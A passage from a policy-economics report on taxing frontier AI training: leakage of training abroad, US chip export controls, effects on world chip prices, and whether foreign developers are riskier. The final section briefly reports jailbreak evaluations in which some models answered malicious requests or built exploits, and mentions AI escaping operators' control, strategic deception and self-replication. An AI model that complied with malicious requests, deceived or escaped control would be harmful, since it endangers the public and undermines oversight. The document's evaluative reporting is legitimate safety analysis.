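*The mobility of plants.* A data centre is about as hard to move as a steelworks, but a training run is easier to move because a developer can rent a data centre abroad. A steelmaker can't send one month's production to a rented blast furnace. Leakage should therefore be greater for AI than for steel, provided that suitable computers are available abroad. If there is no spare capacity, the developer has to wait for someone to build it, and the difference largely disappears.

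Many companies can make ordinary steel or cement, so customers can usually switch suppliers if one raises its price. Only a few companies can train a frontier model. If the best developers are all in Home, foreign rivals can't easily replace them, and a tax on AI should cause less leakage through lost customers. This holds only while the foreign rivals are behind. Having few producers also makes L hard to predict, because one large developer's decision to leave could change the national total. These developers can afford the lawyers, engineers and contracts needed to move, much like the large French firms that shifted their purchases.

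*Whether every unit does the same harm.* This feature doesn't change how much AI activity leaks, but it changes how much harm a given amount of leakage does. A tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming wherever it is emitted, so an L of 0.12 means that 12 percent of the benefit is lost. A dollar of AI training doesn't cause a fixed amount of harm, so if the few runs that move abroad are the most dangerous ones, the leakage of risk could be large even when L is small.

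## Could AI training move abroad, and could chip controls stop it?

A developer can move a training run abroad fairly easily if a suitable data centre already exists there, but only slowly if someone has to build one. The United States could probably block many such moves by withholding AI chips, but its current controls target Chinese companies and leave American developers free to train in most of the world. Few other countries could block many of these moves.

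### What a training run needs

A frontier training run needs many thousands of AI chips working as one machine. It also needs electricity, a permitted site, engineers, protection against theft and a lot of money.

Chips are easy to ship abroad, but it is hard to gather enough of them in one place. They exchange results constantly during training, so spare chips spread across many small sites are a poor substitute for one large cluster. Chips and the equipment around them also make up most of the cost. *Applying Semiconductor Tariffs to Data Centers Would Cost the U.S. $90 Billion* (CCIA, 2026), a paper from an American technology industry association, cites a market survey in which computing equipment accounted for 78 percent of data-centre spending in 2024, and servers alone for 61 percent. Those figures include data centres' work other than training. For training itself, *The Rising Costs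 of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that staff accounted for 29 to 49 percent of the cost and energy for 2 to 6 percent, with hardware making up the rest. Those estimates stop at the generation of GPT-4, so they are now out of date.

Electricity is a small part of the cost but very hard to move. If energy is 5 percent of the developer's 1 billion dollars, a country with half-price power saves it 25 million, an eighth of the tax. But cheap power doesn't help if a site has too little of it, and new power stations and transmission lines take years to build. Permits can also take years, and they may be getting harder to obtain in the United States. *Trump says he plans to penalise US tech companies*, in The Straits Times, describes host communities there turning against data centres. Local opposition would push some building abroad with or without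 a tax, so that part doesn't count towards L.

Engineers can start a training run in another country and monitor it over the internet, while a small crew on site replaces broken machines. Research on whether taxes drive inventors abroad therefore matters less here than one might expect. Akcigit, Baslandze and Stantcheva (2016), in *Taxation and the International Mobility of Inventors*, found that top income tax rates hardly affect whether the most productive inventors stay in their own country. When a country lets such inventors keep 1 percent more of their income, the number of its own inventors living there rises by about 0.03 percent, and the number of foreign inventors by about 1 percent. These results concern taxes on income rather than on training, but they suggest that a country could lose the computation and keep most of its own researchers.

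Security concerns narrow the choice of country, because the weights of a frontier model are worth stealing and a developer that trains abroad has to trust both the host government and the data centre's operator. Money is the easiest input to move abroad, at least for the largest companies, which pay for data centres out of their own cash flow.

Training is also less tied to where customers are than inference is. Someone who asks a chatbot a question waits for the answer, and distance adds a little delay to every request. Some customers, such as hospitals and banks, may have to keep their data in the country. No customer waits for a response during training, and the developer gets the same weights whether the computers are in Texas or Norway. Moving abroad is therefore an easier way to escape a tax on training than a tax on inference.

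### When leaving pays

The developer in Home would save 200 million dollars in tax by training abroad, but that saving has to cover every extra cost of doing so, including the cost of delay. The other figures in this example are invented.

Suppose computation abroad costs 5 percent more, or 50 million dollars, and security, legal work and extra staff add another 50 million. The finished model will earn 100 million dollars a month, after running costs, for 24 months if the developer trains it in Home. Then a better model replaces it. That date doesn't change if the developer starts late, so each month of delay loses 100 million dollars. With m months of delay, the extra cost of going abroad in millions of dollars is

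100 + 100m

This is below 200 only if m is less than 1, so the developer leaves if it can start abroad within a month, and otherwise stays and pays the tax.

If the chance of disaster is one in 5,000 and the tax is 2 billion dollars, training in Home makes a loss, because the model earns 2.4 billion and costs 3 billion including the tax. Training abroad is still profitable if the delay is under 13 months. If it is longer, the developer cancels the run. A shortage of chips abroad could therefore lead the developer to cancel a run it would otherwise have moved, making L by this route 0 instead of 1 for that run. At the low tax of 20 million dollars, the developer stays in Home even if it could train abroad without delay.

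These calculations assume a single training run. A developer that trains a new model every year can spread the cost of setting up abroad over several runs. If setting up costs 500 million dollars and each run saves 200 million, the developer loses money on a single run but recovers the cost by the third.

### Existing data centres and the next ones

Home's existing data centres would mostly stay in use, because their owners have already paid for the buildings, power connections and chips. But if the tax falls only on training, a company with data centres in Home and Ireland could move much of its training abroad without moving any chips. It would train its next model in Ireland and answer Irish customers' requests from Home. This works only if the Irish site is large enough for a frontier training run and its chips are connected closely enough, which may not be true of a data centre built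 for inference.

A country can lose a planned data centre more easily than an existing one, because the owner can compare countries before spending anything. AI chips also go out of date within a few years, so data centre owners choose where to invest more often than steelmakers do. A tax might therefore cause little leakage in its first year and a good deal by its fifth. A government that measured L early would probably underestimate it.

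Tariffs are a rough comparison. Mint's *While US-China agreement offers trade relief* (2026) describes research finding that American firms that paid more for Chinese goods in the 2018–19 trade conflict took three years on average to find a new supplier elsewhere in Asia. The article adds that firms may keep such suppliers after a trade restriction ends because they have already paid to find them. If AI developers behave the same way, repealing the tax wouldn't bring back all the training that had moved abroad.

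### How much would move?

In January 2026 the United States put a 25 percent tariff on advanced chips but exempted those for American data centres. The most relevant estimate is in CCIA's paper, which considers ending that exemption and extending the tariff to servers. Computing equipment makes up 78 percent of spending on a data centre and the country imports 80 percent of that equipment, so CCIA calculates that the tariff would raise the cost of a data centre by 15.6 percent. CCIA concludes that about 20 percent of the capacity planned for 2026 to 2030 would move abroad, be delayed past 2030 or never be built.

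The 15.6 percent is a reasonable calculation if suppliers pass on the whole tariff. The 20 percent is much weaker. CCIA divides the planned building into three groups and gives each a rate:

| Who is building | Share of planned building | Share of it affected | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large technology companies using their own money | 60% | 10% | 6% |
| Independent developers, mostly using debt | 30% | 40% | 12% |
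| Other companies | 10% | 20% | 2% |

CCIA explains the rates but didn't estimate them from data. It justifies the 40 percent mainly by noting that independent developers expect returns on equity of 11 to 19 percent, so the tariff would use up nearly all of their margin. These firms therefore look fragile, but we can't infer from this how many would give up. CCIA also wants to keep the exemption, and a high number helps its case.

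Even if the 20 percent is right, it combines projects that move, are delayed or are cancelled, so it isn't a leakage rate. CCIA gives no breakdown. The tariff would also raise the cost of every new data centre, whereas a tax on training wouldn't apply to inference, so companies could also respond to the tax by swapping work between sites.

There is better evidence that computation *can* move. After the United States began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in 2022, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of those chips, and data centres there rented computing power to Chinese companies (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026). The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that such rentals would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing by the end of 2027 (Hindustan Times, *China plays long game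 on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*).

So companies will use foreign computers on a large scale, despite the distance and the political risk. But the Chinese companies had a much stronger reason to go abroad than the developer in Home, because they couldn't lawfully buy the best chips at any price, while the developer can stay by paying 20 percent more. The growth in Southeast Asia shows that moving is feasible within a few years, but it is weak evidence of how many developers would move to save 200 million dollars.

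American developers that moved training abroad could also build on existing infrastructure. CCIA lists Canada, Ireland, the Nordic countries and the Gulf as places that higher American costs would make more attractive, and the largest technology companies already have data centres there.

### Why a few countries can block the chips

Data centres in all these places buy from the same few suppliers. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the chips. Taiwan has 92 percent of the world's capacity to make the most advanced processors, according to CCIA. The factories there use light to print circuits onto silicon, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns. Each AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor, and most of it comes from South Korea. Building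 a second supply chain would be slow. CCIA expects even the United States to depend on Taiwan and South Korea through 2030, and puts production costs at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC's Arizona plant 50 percent above those in Taiwan.

A government that controls one of these steps can influence who gets the chips. The United States requires export licences, and its rules cover many chips made in Taiwan because they rely on American technology. Withholding finished chips can affect a foreign data centre within months. A country denied lithography machines finds it harder to produce its own chips, but that effect takes years.

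To protect a tax on AI risk, the United States could license chips for a foreign data centre only if the operator promised not to train frontier models for developers avoiding the tax. It could also ask the host country to adopt a similar tax first. In the break-even calculation, these conditions would make the wait abroad very long, so the developer would pay the tax or cancel the run. No country appears to have used export controls for this purpose, but the United States has recently written a rule that contains some of the necessary provisions.

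### The remote-access rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American export control agency, responded to the Southeast Asian rentals with a rule on remote access to advanced chips, scheduled to take effect three days later. Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or any of 21 other countries under American arms embargoes.

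The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the agency's measure of computing power. That equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), or about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. At an assumed rent of 2.50 dollars per chip-hour, renting 750 chips for about 60 years would cost the billion dollars that the developer in Home spends on one run. The rule therefore covers customers far too small to train a frontier model. Splitting a frontier run between sites would do little to avoid the limit, which applies to linked data centres as a group.

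The rule also applies to chips after delivery. A data centre that later starts renting its installed chips to a restricted company needs permission for the new use (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Operators that already do so on a large scale have 90 days to get a licence. Restricted companies can't avoid the rule by using a middleman, because it also applies when someone else trains or supplies a model for them (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026). If a data centre won't say who its customers are, the supplier is treated as knowing that they are restricted (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

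A tax authority would need much the same information: who is using a foreign data centre, how much computation they use and for whom. The new rule makes suppliers and operators collect some of it.

A second part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their use. But it exempts recipients with headquarters in the United States if their suppliers file monthly reports, so an American developer trying to avoid an American tax could still build in Malaysia. The remote-access part wouldn't stop the developer either, unless the developer also served restricted companies.

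A legal challenge could overturn some or all of the rule. WilmerHale points out that BIS had previously advised that export rules did not cover providing computing power as a service, and had supported a bill to change the law. That bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the agency regulate remote use directly. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026), but it had not become law when BIS released the rule. A tax that relied on the same powers would be open to the same challenge until Congress changed the law.

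### Selling the H200 to China

American policy on direct chip sales to China has changed several times in a year. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, a powerful chip but not its best, to approved Chinese customers. The following month BIS began to judge each licence application for such sales separately instead of presuming it would refuse. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, which include a 25 percent tariff when the chips pass through the United States and a cap on shipments to China at half the number sold to American customers for domestic use.

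The US government approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to congressional data in Head Topics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO*. Many of the chips only reached Hong Kong, because Beijing was restricting imports to help Chinese chipmakers. Financial Express reports that about 600,000 H200s are waiting there. On 17 November, Nvidia said without giving a reason that it had stopped shipping the H200 and related chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter. Trump has suggested that the more advanced Blackwell chips could go to China in two or three years, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

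A data centre takes years to plan and pay for, so a developer considering a move would have to guess what the controls will be when the data centre opens. That uncertainty would discourage some moves even while the rules allow them. But if developers expect Washington to trade the controls away in the next negotiation, some will start building abroad anyway. The 25 percent tariff shows that a government can charge for chips going abroad instead of blocking them, and in principle it could set the charge to match a tax at home.

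### The limits of chip controls

The biggest gap in chip controls is the list of permitted destinations. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) stresses that data centres in allied countries can still buy American chips. American developers would also most want to move to those countries, because they have reliable power and governments the developers can trust. Closing the gap would mean requiring licences for chip exports to almost every country. The Biden administration wrote a similar rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025, but the Trump administration never enforced it and formally withdrew it in November 2026. Trump more recently threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad, but gave no details.

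Chip smuggling is less of a concern with American developers moving abroad than with foreign rivals. A large American developer is unlikely to risk prosecution to save 20 percent on a training run, especially if it can legally move the run to Ireland. A foreign company that can't get chips any other way has more reason to smuggle them. The Institute for Progress forecast that smuggled chips would supply 7 percent of China's advanced computing by the end of 2027.

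China's own chips are a larger problem in the long run. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Chinese-made chips had already taken over much of the home market when the first H200s arrived in August. If those chips become good enough, Chinese developers can train without American permission, and China could sell them to other countries that don't tax AI risk. Controls probably speed this up by pushing Chinese companies to buy from local suppliers. Controls also invite retaliation. China produces 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in semiconductors, and banned exports of it to the United States in December 2024 in response to earlier chip controls. *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Beijing has suspended the ban until 27 January 2027.

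Most countries have no such control over the supply of chips. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea each control an important step in chip production, but using that control against the United States or China would be very risky. If Home were Canada or Britain, its developers could rent computers abroad, and it could do little to restrict the supply of chips there. Home could still ask the United States to refuse export licences on its behalf, but the United States would then be turning away business to protect another country's tax.

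## What does one country's compute tax do to the world price of AI chips?

A compute tax in Home can leak even if no developer moves, because weaker demand in Home makes chips cheaper for developers elsewhere. The share of Home's reduction that this offsets depends mainly on how much chip makers cut production when the price falls. In late 2026 they probably wouldn't cut it much, because customers want far more chips than the industry can make. Over five years production should respond more, so this kind of leakage should shrink.

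### Leakage through the price

The simplest case is a competitive market with many chip makers, many buyers and one world price. Home puts a small tax on compute, and its developers buy fewer chips. At the old price the makers now have some left over, so the price falls until buyers abroad take them or makers stop producing them. Every chip that Home no longer buys therefore either goes abroad or never gets made:

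fall in Home's purchases = rise in purchases abroad + fall in production

The split depends on two elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which a quantity changes when the price changes by 1 percent. Let e be the elasticity of demand abroad (written as a positive number), n the elasticity of supply, and s the share of the world's chips that buyers outside Home purchase.

If the price falls by 1 percent, purchases abroad rise by e percent, which is e × s percent of the world total. Production falls by n percent of the world total. Home's purchases must have fallen by the sum of the two, so

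L = e s / (n + e s)

In a hypothetical market, makers sell 10 million chips a year, 6 million in Home and 4 million abroad, so s is 0.4. If e is 1 and the price falls by 1 percent, customers abroad buy 40,000 more chips. The table shows L for three illustrative values of n.

| Supply elasticity (n) | Fall in production | Rise abroad | Fall in Home's purchases | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed supply) | 0 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 1 |
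| 0.5 | 50,000 | 40,000 | 90,000 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 200,000 | 40,000 | 240,000 | 0.17 |

The tax rate doesn't appear in the formula. A higher tax frees more chips, but roughly the same fraction goes abroad, at least while the tax is small. That fraction does depend on home's size. If home buys only 5 percent of the world's chips, s is 0.95, and with n at 0.5, L is 0.66 instead of 0.44. Home's tax then barely lowers the world price, but the lower price applies to a much larger foreign market.

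Harstad (2012), in *Buy Coal! A Case for Supply-Side Environmental Policy*, derives the same fraction for fossil fuels, where cheaper fuel has the same effect as cheaper chips do here. The match is exact if Home makes no chips.

These figures cover all chips, whatever their use. If Home taxes only training, some developers will keep their chips and use them for inference, so fewer will reach the world market. Buyers abroad may also use their extra chips for inference. L for frontier training could therefore differ from L for chips.

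### How fixed is supply?

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) calls the AI chip supply chain "highly inelastic". Processors, high-bandwidth memory and the packaging step that joins them were all in short supply in 2026.

Memory may stay in short supply the longest. A Samsung executive expects the shortage to be worse in 2027 than in 2026 and to last through 2028 (Chen 2026, *Samsung*). Analysts cited in Maruccia's *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand* expect supply to cover about 60 percent of demand for high-bandwidth memory by the end of 2027. Most of the new plants won't open until 2027 or 2028.

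Long contracts make supply even slower to adjust. Memory makers have been signing three- to five-year agreements that cover up to 70 percent of their capacity (Han 2026, *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals*). Some of Micron's run through 2031 (The Tribune, *Global memory deficit set to prolong Korean chip supercycle through 2028*). If Home introduced its tax next year, buyers would still have to honour those contracts, and manufacturers would still make much of the memory.

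Packaging capacity can grow faster. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* cites estimates that TSMC's monthly packaging capacity will rise from about 106,000 wafers in 2026 to 227,000 in 2027. TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS* (2026) cites a slower forecast from the Taiwanese press, in which capacity doubles between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028. Nvidia is helping to pay for expansion at other suppliers, including through a nearly $3 billion deal with the packaging company Amkor (Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026)).

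TSMC is mostly responding to the orders it expects over several years and would be expanding even at today's price, so it would be a mistake to conclude from a doubling of capacity and a 20 percent price rise that n is about 5. But because TSMC responds to expected orders, a lasting tax might well reduce supply in the end, if it led TSMC to expect fewer orders and build less.

Even now, the supply of AI chips isn't completely fixed, because the same factories also serve other customers. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* (2026) reports an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that moving a quarter of smartphone production on one advanced TSMC process to AI would yield about 700,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin chips. Conversely, if a tax made AI chips less profitable, TSMC could shift some capacity back to phones, and memory makers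 could return to ordinary memory, which is also scarce.

My guess is that n is between 0 and 0.5 for the next two years and between 1 and 2 over five years. If s is 0.4 and e is 1, L by this route would be between 0.44 and 1 for the next two years and between 0.17 and 0.29 over five. These ranges are my judgement from news about shortages, not measurements.

*Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) raises the risk of overcapacity after the shortage. A company that has already paid for a plant will usually keep it running as long as the price covers its operating costs. If the tax arrived after the new plants had opened, chipmakers might cut production very little, and much of what Home stopped buying would go abroad at low prices.

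### Queues

The formula assumes that anyone willing to pay the price can get a chip. That was false in early 2026, when TSMC turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more production, according to Maruccia's *TSMC struggles to meet surging AI chip demand amid data center boom*. When a supplier rations chips like this, the price can be well below what some customers would pay.

A modest tax might then not change the number of chips in Home. If a chip costs $40,000 and is worth $60,000 to a developer in Home, a 20 percent tax adds $8,000 and the developer still wants it. The government collects revenue, but purchases stay the same in Home and elsewhere, so the tax causes no leakage and doesn't reduce risk.

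At a tax of 25,000 dollars, the developer would give up its place in the queue. The next customer takes the chip without needing a lower price. If that customer is abroad, L is 1 for that chip.

### When one seller sets the price

Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8 percent in the quarter to October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). With that margin, Nvidia can absorb part of a tax by cutting its price. *A Novel IaaS Tax Model as Leverage Towards Green Cloud Computing* gives the usual rule that in a competitive market, the side less able to respond to the price bears more of the tax. But a monopolist chooses the price. *Why a Non-Discriminatory Royalty Surcharge Is Not Chip-Neutral* (2026), a paper about Qualcomm's modem chips, shows that under its assumptions about demand, a monopolist passes on at most half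 of a tax. Under other assumptions, it could pass on more.

CCIA, by contrast, assumes that chip buyers would bear nearly all of a tariff because they have no other supplier. I think this assumption fits a shortage better than normal times. While customers are waiting for chips, Nvidia has little reason to offer a discount. Once the shortage ends, it may have to choose between a lower margin and fewer sales.

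If Nvidia absorbs half of Home's 20 percent tax, developers there pay only about 10 percent more for chips and cut their purchases less than the government intended. To get the intended cut, Home would need to roughly double the rate. Nvidia's lower profit might also leave it with less money for its suppliers' new plants, which would slow chip production everywhere.

The effect abroad depends on whether Nvidia can charge each country a different price. If it can, and it has spare capacity, it offers the discount only in Home, and L by this route is zero. If it charges one world price, buyers abroad get the discount too. L is then 0.29, assuming linear demand, constant production costs and foreign customers who account for 40 percent of the market's response to price. In a competitive market with the same constant costs, L would be zero because the price couldn't fall below cost. If Nvidia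 has no spare capacity, charging separate prices does little to reduce L, because it earns more by selling Home's unwanted chips abroad than by leaving them unmade.

### When export controls split the market

American export controls keep some foreign buyers out of this market, so a lower Nvidia price doesn't help a Chinese developer that can't get the chips. Nvidia's latest forecast assumes no revenue from data-centre computing chips in China, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026).

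Export controls on China reduce L only slightly. If China had been buying 1 million of the 4 million chips sold outside Home, cutting it off leaves a market of 9 million chips, with one third sold abroad. With n at 0.5, L falls from 0.44 to 0.40. If supply is fixed, L stays at 1 because buyers in permitted countries buy every chip that Home gives up. The controls would have a much larger effect if they covered nearly every country without a similar tax.

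### Taxing chips at the factory

Another remedy is to tax each chip where it is made. Buyers in every country would then pay the tax as part of the price, and developers abroad would get no discount when Home's demand fell. Sastry and colleagues consider computing hardware a good place to intervene partly because so few companies make it. According to The Decoder, the main AI chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD are all moving to the same TSMC process, so a tax at the factory would reach all of them.

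Leakage now comes from makers outside the tax, who can sell more at the higher price. Suppose Taiwan taxes its 92 percent of world capacity, and the elasticity is 0.5 for the other makers' supply and 1 for world demand (both illustrative). In the market of 10 million chips, a 1 percent price rise cuts purchases by 100,000. The untaxed makers produce 4,000 more, so taxed output falls by 104,000 and L is 0.04. If untaxed makers had 30 percent of the market and a supply elasticity of 2, L would be 0.38. Growth in China's chip industry could bring about something like the second case, and the tax would encourage that growth.

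The difficulty of building new chip plants causes a tax on Home's buyers to leak, but it reduces leakage from a tax at the factory. Harstad similarly finds that a coalition should restrict its own fuel supply more than its own fuel demand when supply elsewhere hardly responds to price.

A factory tax also does little in the short run during a shortage. If makers would produce the same number of chips with or without the tax, it comes out of their profits or the buyers' surplus. It reduces the supply of chips later, when lower profits lead to fewer new plants.

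A factory tax is also poorly aimed, because TSMC doesn't know whether a chip will be used to train a frontier model or forecast the weather. A government could refund the tax for harmless uses, but then it would have to monitor data centres, which a factory tax was supposed to avoid. It could at least charge a fixed sum per unit of computing power. Faivre and Cen discuss a sales tax on data-centre compute that would be a percentage of the price. Such a tax would rise whenever a shortage raised prices, even though a shortage doesn't make chips more dangerous.

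Most countries couldn't levy a factory tax. Taiwan could, and the United States might approximate one by taxing American chip designers on their worldwide sales. If Home were Britain, it would have to persuade one of them to levy the tax, and the revenue would go to that government.

### Restricting supply as well as demand

Home could instead reduce chip production by as much as its purchases fall. In the example with n at 0.5, both would fall by 90,000. The price then wouldn't change, so buyers abroad would have no reason to buy more. This works only if Home controls enough production.

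Harstad gives a rule for dividing the tax when a coalition both uses and produces fuel. If the coalition does not try to improve its terms of trade, a fraction L of the tax should fall on its producers and the remaining 1 − L on its users. L is the leakage from cutting demand, with n counting only supply outside the coalition. With L at 0.44, a 20 percent tax becomes about 9 percent on chip makers and 11 percent on users. If the coalition were the United States, Taiwan and South Korea, L would be close to 1 because outside supply would be small, so most of the tax should fall on the makers.

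Harstad's main, more radical proposal is for the coalition to buy foreign coal, oil and gas deposits and leave them in the ground. It needs to buy only the deposits that are barely worth extracting, which their owners will sell cheaply because they expect little profit from them. Foreign producers then have no marginal deposits left to open when the price rises a little, so the coalition can restrict its own supply without foreign supply growing in response. In the model, this gives the best possible outcome for the world, even though some countries never join.

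Governments could try this with chips, since buyers already reserve factory capacity years ahead. Nvidia's supply commitments reached $390 billion in October, according to Tom's Hardware. A government could reserve memory or packaging capacity and leave it idle, or buy finished chips and store them. *The Stockpile Solution* suggests buying and storing fossil fuels in the same way.

I doubt that buying up chip-making capacity would work well. It would raise the price and encourage companies to build more plants, which they can do with enough money and the right machines. Nobody can build a new coal deposit, but Harstad acknowledges a milder version of this problem, in which countries search for new deposits or invest in cheaper extraction. Stored chips would also soon be obsolete, so the government would have to keep buying new ones.

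Buying up AI chip capacity would also be expensive during a shortage, because almost all of it is comfortably profitable. Nvidia's data-centre sales were 107.6 billion dollars in the quarter to October. Buying a tenth of those chips at that rate for a year would cost about 43 billion dollars, even before the purchases pushed up the price. If Howell's overcapacity arrives, owners of half-used plants might sell for much less, so a government that wanted to close some plants would do better to wait until then.

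## Could a tax raise the risk while it cuts AI activity at home?

A tax could raise the risk if the AI work that grows abroad is dangerous enough compared with the work that stops at home. When L is 0.3, the foreign work would need to have more than 3.3 times as much expected harm per dollar as the domestic work for total risk to rise. Many foreign developers seem less careful than the best American ones, but some American developers are careless too, and nobody has measured the difference in expected harm.

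### From activity to risk

Call the fall in Home's AI activity A, and the expected harm per unit of activity the risk intensity, r. The tax cuts the risk created in Home by A × r_home. Activity abroad grows by L × A, which adds a risk of L × A × r_abroad. World risk therefore changes by

−A (r_home − L r_abroad)

Risk leakage is the rise in risk created abroad as a share of the fall in risk created at home:

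risk leakage = L × (r_abroad ÷ r_home)

If this is above 1, the tax has backfired.

Suppose, as before, that a billion dollars of training in Home carries 200 million dollars of expected harm. The table shows what happens if the tax cuts training in Home by a billion dollars and L is 0.3. The ratios are illustrative.

| Risk per dollar abroad ÷ risk per dollar in Home | Fall in expected harm from Home | Rise in expected harm from abroad | Share of the gain lost |
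|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200 million | $60 million | 30% |
| 2 | $200 million | $120 million | 60% |
| 4 | $200 million | $240 million | 120% |

The tax raises the overall risk whenever the ratio is above 1 ÷ L. With L at 0.12, the average in one set of carbon models, foreign work would have to be more than eight times as risky as work at home. With L at 0.44, as in one of the chip-price examples, 2.3 times as risky would be enough. With L at 1, the tax would raise the risk if foreign work were even slightly riskier.

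A single ratio for "abroad" can mislead, because each leakage route involves different people. When a developer from Home moves a training run to Norway, the ratio is probably close to 1, or a little higher if the site is easier to break into. When a foreign rival wins customers, the ratio depends on that rival. When chips get cheaper, it depends on the buyer, which might be a careless frontier developer or a weather service.

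Suppose L is 0.3. Home's own developers moving abroad account for 0.2, and they are as risky there as at home, a ratio of 1. Growth by rivals that are four times as risky accounts for the other 0.1. Risk leakage is then 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.6, which is below 1, so the tax still reduces total risk. Applying the ratio of 4 to all the leakage would give 1.2 and wrongly suggest that the tax increases it.

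### Where the harm lands

Moving a dangerous training run abroad does little to protect people in Home. An engineered virus spreads between countries, and a program that escapes its operators' control could reach computers anywhere on the internet. Home might even be worse off, since its inspectors can't visit the foreign data centre and its courts can't order a shutdown there.

Other harms, such as noise, local pollution and higher electricity bills, stay near the data centre. If a tax on those harms drives the data centre abroad, Home gets the full benefit even when L is 1, and the people near the new site suffer the harms instead.

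Harm to users occurs where the users are. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, describes a growing number of lawsuits alleging that chatbots encouraged people to harm themselves before their suicides. Someone in Home who uses such a chatbot faces the same danger wherever the company trained it.

### Are foreign developers less careful?

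The broadest comparison comes from grades the same index published in July 2026. Seven independent experts graded the safety practices of nine developers on a scale from 0 to 4.3.

| Developer | Based in | Overall score | Grade for existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | United States (parent company) | 2.01 | D |
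| Meta | United States | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | United States | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F |

The American developers average 1.78 and the Chinese ones 0.74. But the gap between Anthropic and xAI is 2.01 points, nearly twice the gap between those averages, so it matters a lot which company gains the business. If France alone taxed AI and Mistral's customers moved to Anthropic, the grades would suggest a ratio below 1. The highest grade on existential safety, the part of the index closest to the purpose of an AI risk tax, is a D+.

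These scores can't go into the formula, because a developer with twice the score doesn't necessarily cause half the expected harm. The Future of Life Institute also acknowledges that it's hard to tell poor safety from poor disclosure using public evidence. The four developers with the lowest scores are the four that didn't answer its survey, so their low grades may be partly due to missing answers.

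Tests of the models themselves avoid that problem. In 2025 CAISI, the AI testing centre in the US Commerce Department, tried a common technique for getting round safeguards on several models. With this technique, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests and the American models answered 8 percent, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The ratio of about 12 measures how often the models comply, not how much harm follows. CAISI also isn't a neutral evaluator. The same announcement quotes the Commerce Secretary calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

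A newer Chinese model did better in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It refused most malicious cyber requests, even when testers used a public jailbreak. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, though much more often than American ones. But it never refused to build working exploits for software flaws when the request had no openly malicious purpose.

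Models don't divide neatly into American ones with strong safeguards and Chinese ones with weak safeguards. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports Concordia AI's tests of models from 15 developers. Concordia AI is a social enterprise that works on AI safety. In its tests, only the Claude and GPT families, from Anthropic and OpenAI, consistently scored above 80 on safeguards, while Google's models, which are also American, did not.

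China's rules give developers less reason to prepare for catastrophes. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* cites Zhang Linghan, a Chinese law professor, who says the country's frontier regulation doesn't require regular adversarial testing and relies mainly on researchers' ethics and reports to the government. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that Chinese developers generally treat safety as a legal duty rather than a research priority, and that regulators concentrate on political and other sensitive content. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that one major state-affiliated think tank ranks loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it thinks this is unlikely to happen soon.

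But some Chinese rules go further than what companies elsewhere do voluntarily. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) praised practices that Chinese law encourages or requires, including content labelling and incident reporting. Research practices may also be converging. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) tests models for cyber offence, strategic deception, self-replication and other dangers that also worry American researchers. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites an observation that the laboratory's evaluations increasingly resemble American and British ones.

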